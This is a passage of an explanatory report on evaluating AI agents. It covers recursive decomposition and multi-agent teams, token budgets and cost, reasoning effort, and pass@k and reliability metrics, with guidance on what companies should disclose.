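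Going beyond depth 1 had mixed effects. GPT-5 gained another 18 points on OOLONG-Pairs but only 2 on OOLONG, equivalent to about one of its 50 tasks. Qwen3-Coder did worse on CodeQA with every added level. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute its losses to syntax errors in the code it writes, a problem that carries over into the sub-calls.

With GPT-5, the average OOLONG-Pairs task cost $0.69 at depth 0 and $0.39 at depth 3, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. This isn't a comparison at equal token budgets, though, because the sub-calls went to a cheaper model.

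*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, also found that one level of recursion helps on hard tasks. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0% to 42.1% on OOLONG at depth 1. When the task was as easy as finding one phrase in a long text, recursion lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per task from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. At depth 2, the models tended to make endless sub-calls. The study ran only 20 samples per condition, once each, so the drop to 70% represents six failures. However, chance is unlikely to explain the nearly hundredfold slowdown.

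Small details of the prompt can determine how many calls a run makes. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to add a warning about the cost of sub-calls to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because the model otherwise made thousands of them for basic tasks.

### Teams of agents

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. In the independent design, the agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed the workers, and in the decentralised one, the agents debated each other. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between workers.

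The results depended heavily on the task. On Finance Agent, which imitates the work of an entry-level analyst, the centralised team raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its workers could study news, company filings and operations separately. On PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in Minecraft and each step depends on the one before, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the independent agents 17.0%. In one example, one agent looked up a recipe, a second checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, some only slightly. Across all benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

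Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only six benchmarks, and on two of them each configuration ran just 20 tasks. Still, it makes sense that coordination helps less when one agent already does well.

It is less clear how much of the Finance Agent gain came from teamwork. The study describes its budgets as matched in total reasoning tokens, but it also lists 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since both had nearly the same overall success rate, the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens, which may explain some of the gain. The PlanCraft losses are more convincing as a result, because the teams probably did worse despite using more tokens.

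In the same study, the number of turns also grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents on software development tasks, while total tokens kept rising. A company could therefore cite tokens per agent to present a larger team as more efficient, even though the whole system costs more to run.

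In Anthropic's research system, a well-known commercial example, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the search and passes parts of it to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The news site The Decoder reported that this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The Decoder also reported that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as a standard chat. Single agents use about four times as many as a chat, so the system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

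Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the larger number of tokens they can put into a problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. There is still a case for using multiple agents, because a single agent may have no useful way to spend that many tokens in one context window, and giving each subagent its own window removes that limit. Testing whether this is true for a given task requires giving a single agent the same number of tokens and comparing the results.

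### The depth-0 run at a matched budget

Most announcements compare a team on a large budget with a single agent on a small one. The gain has two parts:

Score(d, large) − Score(0, small) = [Score(d, large) − Score(0, large)] + [Score(0, large) − Score(0, small)]

The first bracket is the effect of decomposition, and the second is the effect of using more tokens. Suppose a tree of calls scores 60% with 2.42 million tokens per task, and a single agent scores 40% with 200,000. If the single agent would score 55% with 2.42 million tokens, decomposition accounts for 5 of the 20 points. This calculation requires a depth-0 run with the larger token budget.

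Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require chaining several facts. They tested four models with budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens (tokens of intermediate reasoning) and gave every design the same total. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and the best of five team designs, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap had almost closed, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

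These budgets were upper limits, and the systems didn't use them equally. Under a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible thinking in a sequential team as it did alone. The single agent's results are therefore more impressive than they would be if both systems had used their budgets equally.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

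I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal single agent that reads everything should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes messages.

Real models fall short of this ideal because they use long or messy contexts badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% a sequential team overtook it. The argument also assumes that the team has no extra information. Workers with search tools can find documents that were never in C, but Tran and Kiela tested only text questions without tools.

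Studies of other tasks have found gains that survive a matched budget:

- *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data. With GPT-5.5, orchestration produced gains of 37 to 47 points on some benchmarks. Forcing the single agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated one, closed only 7% to 37% of the gap. The single agent was a weak opponent, however. On three of the four benchmarks with the largest gains, it had answered 89% to 99% of the tasks without using a tool.
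- *SwarmBench* (2026) gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the average budget of a swarm and let it revise its work until the money ran out. This helped on most of the four tasks tested, but didn't account for the swarm's whole advantage.
- *ClinicalAgents* (2026) scored 0.511 on medical decisions with GPT-5.2, against 0.458 for a majority vote over seven runs of a simpler pipeline, and used about 22% of the tokens. Voting was a poor use of the extra budget, since going from three runs to seven had added only 0.001.

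These studies suggest that teams of agents help little on self-contained reasoning questions and more on work that involves searching or using tools. Readers can't use these results to estimate the size of the effect for a new system, so a company that credits its gain to decomposition needs to run its own control.

The single-agent control should use the same model, tools and tasks as the multi-agent system. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent ones, but the single-agent part of the benchmark contained the tasks that used the most tokens, so the difference is not evidence that teamwork saves tokens. The builders should also tune the single agent as carefully as the team and encourage it to use its budget.

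*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of tax cases, has a good design for this. Before looking at the main results, the researchers chose one orchestrated configuration to compare with a tuned single agent. They matched the token budgets on separate development cases, then planned five runs of each system on the same 40 test cases. They also compared the single agent with whichever configuration scored highest, but didn't treat that as confirmation, because a configuration picked for its high score may have been lucky.

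### Who wrote the decomposition

People can also do part of the splitting in advance. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested this on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, an RLM of depth 1 solved 50.6%, and the RLM with hand-written hints on how to split the problems solved 65.6%. So 15 of the 27 points gained came from hints that people wrote for this benchmark.

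The hints are detailed instructions for the model to have a planner turn each problem into a graph of subproblems, solve the graph layer by layer and verify each answer before using it. They include a rule that the top-level model must not do any mathematics itself, and a warning that "just think harder in the REPL" (the Python session) scores about 0%, a figure that presumably came from running the benchmark. On the mathematics problems, the RLM scored 5.6% without hints and 32.0% with them, compared with 26.0% for the plain model. Similar hints lowered the plain model's overall score to 28.6%, so they helped only in combination with the sub-calls.

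Zhang, Kraska and Khattab publish both the hints and the score without them, and others should do the same. If a company published only the 65.6%, readers would credit the system with planning that its staff had done. Building a plan into a product is fine, and software for tax returns probably should contain one, but the score then applies only to tasks that fit the plan. A customer with different tasks would need someone to write another plan.

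### What to disclose about decomposition

Most agent benchmarks record only whether the final answer was right. As Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out, such a score hides redundant turns, failed workers and the tokens spent on coordination. The report has to supply them. For an invented system, a sufficient disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example |
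|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 3 |
| Realised depth | Median 1; 4% of runs reached 3 |
| Branching | Median 5 subtasks per split, with a limit of 50 |
| Number of agents | One orchestrator and up to 8 workers at a time, each with its own context; the model used for each role |
| Author of the decomposition | The model plans each task from a general prompt, which is published; no hints for this benchmark |
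| Checking steps | A second call reviews every result and allows two retries; no voting |
| Tokens per task | Mean 2.4 million, summed over all agents |
| Depth-0 control | 55% for a single agent with the same model, tools, tasks and token budget, against 60% for the full system |

The token total has to include tokens used by planners, checkers and any workers whose results the system threw away. When a paper on a multi-agent system leaves this number out, Meiklejohn assumes it is high, and readers should assume the same when a company announcement omits it.

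## Token budget, compute and cost

When a run reaches its token budget, the harness stops it and the grader scores whatever the agent has produced so far. A half-finished patch usually scores zero, so a low score can mean either that the agent couldn't do the tasks or that it ran out of tokens while doing them.

### Why more tokens help

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they take more steps and need more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. It reports that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a skilled human would take. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human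 expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Extra tokens also let an agent check its work and recover from mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) used a language model to search 1,634 run records from three benchmarks. Agents that fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. Agents that verified their answers, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some of the difference may exist because easier tasks leave more room for checking. But they fit AISI's observation that extra compute helps most where an agent can test its own work, as in coding and hacking, and least where feedback is weak or absent.

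### What AISI measured

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models at AISI: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same harness on five benchmarks. The study also reuses AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which bring the total to 12 models. On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of these attempts it received feedback on whether its submitted answers were right. The harness summarised the history once it passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A separate model ended attempts that kept repeating the same answer.

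The budgets cover everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not the tokens used by models that judged its answers.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget | AISI's budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | 0.93 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 coding tasks | 0.47 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
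| FrontierMath | 12 expert mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | 1 network attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by nearly as much as their averages, and FrontierMath has only 12 problems.

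The small gains on the two coding benchmarks depend on the starting budget. TerminalBench normally limits time instead of tokens, allowing between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these time limits to token budgets by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit was reached. The 1.3-point gain is measured from the 3.3-hour limit, or 7.3 million tokens, although the median task allows only 15 minutes.

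AISI's July post starts from 1 million tokens and reports much larger figures: about 25% on the two coding benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam when it rises to 5 million. AISI doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The Humanity's Last Exam figure must be relative, because the paper reports an average gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. The average score at 5 million was 41.7%, so a relative gain of 22% means a rise of about 7.5 points, from about 34%. The coding figure is probably relative too, which would make it about 13 points. Readers who took both figures for points would overestimate the gains two- to threefold.

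The way McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves also matters. If run i first produces a correct answer after κ(i) tokens, it scores 0 at every budget below κ(i) and 1 from there on. The curve is the average over all runs:

S(t) = share of runs with κ(i) ≤ t

This curve can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. When the agent gets no feedback, a user wouldn't know which of its answers to keep. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered solve rates on most of the benchmarks. The curves therefore show how often an agent finds a correct answer at some point, which is more often than a user could count on getting one.

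### Plateaus and newer models

If a score curve is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on what the model can achieve. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, a rate of one point per tenfold increase. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. The threshold is sensitive to small differences, since 0.3 points on TerminalBench is only one or two of a model's 430 runs with or without feedback.

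A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the curves for the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small budget can hide much of this progress. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On its hacking exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a company reported its own model's horizon at 50 million tokens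 and a rival's at 2.5 million, it could appear to have a sevenfold lead over an equally good model.

### When more tokens don't help

Raising the token limit has no effect on an agent that finishes before reaching it, whereas raising the reasoning effort changes how the agent works from its first step.

The HAL team compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. HAL's abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The models are now old, and for Anthropic's models "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

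The pattern still appears in newer models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The drop therefore shows that a buyer can pay for extra effort without solving more tasks, but not that the extra effort made the model worse.

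The increase in cost is much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, partly because it made 28 model calls instead of 15. The largest such increase for any model was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made four times as many calls with no reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's most expensive run in ARC Prize's Standard harness was the one with reasoning set to "none".

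Small samples make it hard to tell whether more effort improves an agent's score. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a particle physics analysis at four effort levels, with three sessions at each. Low-effort sessions scored at most 11% of the expert result. Medium, high and maximum effort averaged 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium sessions alone ranged from 8% to 89%. Maximum effort cost $69 per session and medium cost $34, with no detectable gain from the extra spending.

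Some runs use more tokens because they are going badly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task and ranked each set of four runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs more often viewed and edited the same files again. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because an agent that is stuck uses more tokens whatever its limit. Bai and colleagues also found that the extra tokens used on tasks every model failed ranged from under 0.5 million for GPT-5 to about 2 million for Kimi K2. Raising the limit therefore adds more to the cost of running an agent that keeps working on tasks it can't solve.

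### When two curves cross

Suppose agent A scores 40% with 1 million tokens per task and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. Agent B scores 30% and gains 25. With b as the budget in millions of tokens, their scores are

A(b) = 40 + 10 log₁₀(b)

B(b) = 30 + 25 log₁₀(b)

The two agents both score 46.7% when 15 log₁₀(b) = 10, which gives b = 10^(2/3), or about 4.6 million tokens. A scores higher at any smaller budget and B at any larger one, so each company could truthfully publish a chart with its own agent ahead.

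*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four small models without tools and found that their ranking changed with the token limit. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B, 62.4% to 48.6%, but GPT-OSS led from 512 tokens upward. Part of this reversal comes from models being cut off before they answer. On a harder mathematics set at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest overall score, but Qwen3 32B led on the questions that all four models finished. These limits are very small for agents, so the study shows that rankings can flip, but not how often they do for agents.

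In a review of ways to measure ability, METR treats the score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be tokens, money or time. This leaves several options for reducing a curve to one number:

- **Score at fixed expenditure** is s(x) at a chosen x. Most benchmarks report this. At 1 million tokens A leads by 10 points, and at 10 million B leads by 5.
- **Score at the plateau** is the score once further spending adds almost nothing. It suits curves that flatten early, like those on HealthBench. For A and B it is undefined, because both are still rising.
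- **Expenditure at fixed score** is the least spending that reaches a target. For 35%, A needs 0.32 million tokens and B needs 1.6 million. For 60%, A needs 100 million and B only 16 million.

METR also lists the slope, which is the extra score for each proportional increase in spending. From the slope, a reader could see that B is the better choice for anyone with a large budget. None of these measures is best for every purpose, but a company that chooses one after seeing the results can usually find one that favours it.

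Curves like these are normally plotted with a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts make progress look better than it is, because a steady climb means exponentially rising cost. Raising Agent A's score from 40% to 50% takes 9 million more tokens per task, and raising it to 60% takes another 90 million.

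### The cost of a success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one figure. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, it takes 1/R attempts on average to get a success. The expected cost of a correct answer is then

cost-of-pass = C / R

An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5. An agent that costs $12 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time has one of $20. On 100 tasks, the first agent spends $200 and solves 40, while the second spends $1,200 and solves 60. The second agent's 20 additional successes cost $50 each, which may still be worthwhile if the tasks are valuable enough.

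Erol and colleagues define this figure for a single problem, and it is infinite if the model never succeeds. Averaging over a benchmark hides those cases. The $2 agent might have a 40% chance on every task, or it might solve the same 40 of 100 tasks every time and never solve the rest. Both average $5 per success, but retrying helps only in the first case. The calculation also works only if someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

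Cost per success also depends on the budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, tracked it as the budget rose. It was high at small budgets because few attempts succeeded, then fell, then rose again as failed runs went on longer. A company that wants to look economical can report the lowest cost per success, even if its headline accuracy came from a much larger budget.

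In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, the cost per passing run ranged from $0.38 for DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort to $14.67 for Astra 6 at maximum effort. Only 6 of the 20 configurations were on the cost frontier, meaning that no other configuration did as well for less.

### Tokens, dollars or minutes

A token count measures the amount of work and doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. But providers count tokens differently, and a token from a large model costs far more than one from a small model. At HAL's prices, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus 4.1 was on the efficiency frontier in 3 of 8 benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but in only 1 when it was measured in dollars.

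Using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to find out what was missing.

Dollar costs, the natural unit for a buyer, go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release, which would cut a cost of $10 per task to $2 without any change to the agent. Readers can recalculate the cost at current prices if a report gives the token counts and the date of the price list.

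Wall-clock time matters to anyone waiting for a result, and it is the only one of the three units that running subagents in parallel can reduce. It is also the hardest to reproduce. HAL runs many tasks at once, and providers' rate limits can slow them down, so its timings may not reflect ordinary use. A model on faster servers also gets more tokens within the same time limit, so time limits are a poor way to match budgets.

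### Which tokens count

Two reports can give very different token counts for the same work. The harness resends the history at every step, so providers cache the results of processing it and charge less when the model reads it again. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) separates four kinds of token: new input at full price, input written to the cache at its own price, input read from the cache at a discount, and output.

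Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, counted all four over ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Depending on what the count includes, the same work comes to:

| What the count includes | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Everything | 993 million |
| Everything except cached reads | 52 million |
| Output only | 3.6 million |

Cached reads made up 94.8% of the total. This was one person's work and included long sessions, so a benchmark may have a different mix. With this mix, a budget of 50 million tokens that includes cached reads would leave only about 2.6 million for everything else. A limit of 2.5 million tokens in one report could therefore be almost the same as a limit of 50 million in another. This also helps explain how AISI's hacking runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

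One remedy is to convert all token counts to a common scale. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) weights each kind of token by its list price, so that an output token counts as much as six new input tokens. This is useful within one study, but the weights change with the provider and the date, so publishing the separate counts is safer.

Several other items are easy to leave out:

- **Reasoning tokens.** Providers bill for them even when the user can't see the reasoning.
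- **Subagents.** Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last call each subagent made. Relying on it would have undercounted the subagents' tokens tenfold.
- **Discarded attempts.** If the system makes four attempts and submits one, the cost is that of all four.
- **Judges.** A model that helps the system choose or revise an answer counts towards the total. One that only grades the final answer for the benchmark doesn't, though it adds to the cost of the evaluation. In *CoworkerBench*, grading a run took a median of 14 minutes, almost as long as the 15 minutes the agent took.

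METR would go further and include costs outside the model, such as the computers an agent uses for experiments.

### Are curves worth the expense?

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argued that single scores hide both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. Brown proposed publishing performance at different levels of compute and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. The safety argument is strong, because someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to stop at a benchmark's default limit. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's March tests were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

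The usual objection is that this costs too much. HAL skipped Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark after estimating that the run would cost $20,000. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr accepts that benchmark authors often can't afford to spend more, but thinks their scores understate agents' abilities as a result. On WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on work that would cost hundreds of dollars for a human to do.

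A curve doesn't need a separate set of runs for each budget, so the objection is weaker than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task at the largest budget, recorded when the correct answer appeared, and worked out the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs. The whole curve therefore costs no more than the runs at the largest budget. METR cautions that an agent that knows it has a small budget may plan differently, so a curve from long runs can be inaccurate for short ones. A few separate runs at a low limit would show whether this matters.

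A company that can afford to test at only one modest token budget can report the share of runs that hit the limit as a substitute for testing at larger budgets. In AISI's tests without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, but no HealthBench runs did. This suggests that a larger budget might raise the TerminalBench score but probably wouldn't raise the HealthBench score.

### Bigger tasks or more effort

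Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent's token count may rise. The agent may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it may be using more compute on the same task, which Redwood Research calls inference scaling. A rising token count therefore isn't always a sign that a company raised its score by paying for more compute on the same tasks.

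An agent's cost should be judged as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. Suppose a human costs $100 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $5, which is 5% of the human cost. If a newer agent completes a ten-hour task for $50, it has spent ten times as much, but the fraction is still 5%. If it needs $50 to succeed at the one-hour task, the fraction has risen to 50%, and progress that keeps raising the fraction will soon stop being worth the money.

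Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though it illustrates the argument with invented data. AISI's comparison of tokens with human time offers some support, since it found a power law with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice the tokens. However, AISI also gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which suggests a much steeper rise. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the relationship is too uncertain to settle the question. In AISI's hacking exercises, at least, even a $60 agent run costs far less than 14 hours of a skilled person's time.

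### What to disclose about budget and cost

One paragraph can hold nearly everything a reader needs. For agent B from the example above, it might read:

> The agent scored 30% with a limit of 1 million tokens per task and 55% with 10 million, and its score was still rising. The limits include cached reads, reasoning, subagents and discarded attempts, but not the benchmark's grader. At the larger limit, the average run used 3.5 million cached, 270,000 new input and 30,000 output tokens, and took 22 minutes. It cost $4.40 at list prices on 1 December 2026, or $8 per solved task. The limit ended 31% of these runs. All runs used high reasoning effort.

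If the company also claims to beat a rival, it should give the rival's scores at the same two limits and count tokens the same way for both. The 10-million-token scores alone would show that B beats A by 55% to 50%, but not that A is 10 points better for a customer who can afford only a tenth as many tokens.

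## Repeated attempts and the choice of answer

Many evaluations run an agent several times on each task, so the company needs a rule for turning several outcomes into one result. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task and makes five independent attempts. The usual rules give:

| Rule | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of single attempts | An average attempt is right | 40% |
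| pass@5 | At least one of the five is right | 92.2% |
| pass^5 | All five are right | 1.0% |
| Majority vote | The most common answer is right | 31.7% if all wrong attempts give the same answer |
| Selection by a checker | The attempt that a program or model rates highest is right | 40% if the checker picks at random, 92.2% if it is perfect |
| Retrying until the grader says yes | The grader accepts one of up to five tries | 92.2% |

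Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt is right (pass@5) is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%, and the chance that all five are right (pass^5) is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. If the agent instead submits its most common answer, it does better when its wrong answers vary. If no two wrong answers match, two right answers are enough to win the vote, and the agent produces at least two 66.3% of the time.

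### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

In practice nobody knows an agent's true chance of success, so evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex, gave the standard method for pass@k. Make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and compute

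pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If one of four attempts succeeded, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 50%. *τ-bench* (2024), which proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, estimates it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. Both papers then average over the tasks.

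Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k is biased. With a true success rate of 40% and five attempts per task, this estimate averages 80.8%, while the true pass@5 is 92.2%.

The proper formula still assumes independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who use the number of test cases in a single submission as n. Suppose a program passes eight of its ten tests. This is one failed attempt at the task, but if each test counts as an attempt, n is 10, c is 8 and pass@3 is 100%.

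The best settings also depend on k. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. Two scores in the same report may therefore come from systems with different settings.

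### When some tasks are harder than others

Each task has its own success rate, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of the tasks' separate pass@k values, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives a different result. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average is still 40%, but

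pass@5 = (99.8% + 41.0%) / 2 = 70.4%

pass^5 = (16.8% + 0.001%) / 2 = 8.4%

The average-rate shortcut would have given 92.2% for pass@k and 1.0% for pass^k. It overstates pass@k because extra attempts add little on tasks the agent almost never solves, and it understates pass^k because the agent solves some tasks almost every time.

Results from SRE-Bench show how large the error can be. This benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. According to DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, experts spent over 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives these scores:

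| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Within four, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

The shortcut is off by more than 27 points for Sol. Extra attempts recovered about 93% of what Astra missed in one attempt, but only 29% of what Sol missed. Astra's failures were mostly due to chance, while Sol seems unable to do many of the tasks at all.

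OpenAI labels these scores well because it states the number of attempts and gives both figures for both models. A reader can see that Astra leads by 32.1 points in one attempt and by 30.5 within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score of 99.2% with Sol's one-attempt score of 55.9% would have shown a lead of 43.3 points.

### Reliability

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 57.4%. But Astra succeeded in all 20 attempts on 46.9% of the tasks (its pass^20 score), and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. A business that wants to hand over a routine job would much prefer Astra, despite the similar averages.

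Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.9% means very little for this kind of work. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt, and a real company can't do that after an agent has refunded the wrong customer. The user may not even know that another attempt is needed, since many failed attempts ended cleanly after making valid changes to the records.

### Who picks the right attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k attempts. In their experiments, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. The score was 44.5% when they chose without the oracle, submitting only the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token.

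The single-attempt score is what a random choice would achieve, and pass@k is the most any selection rule could achieve, because no rule can pick a correct answer that the system never generated. Codex's rule gained 6.8 of a possible 39.8 points, about a sixth. The same comparison works for any system that generates many answers and submits one, provided the company publishes the single-attempt score, pass@k, and the score with its selection rule.

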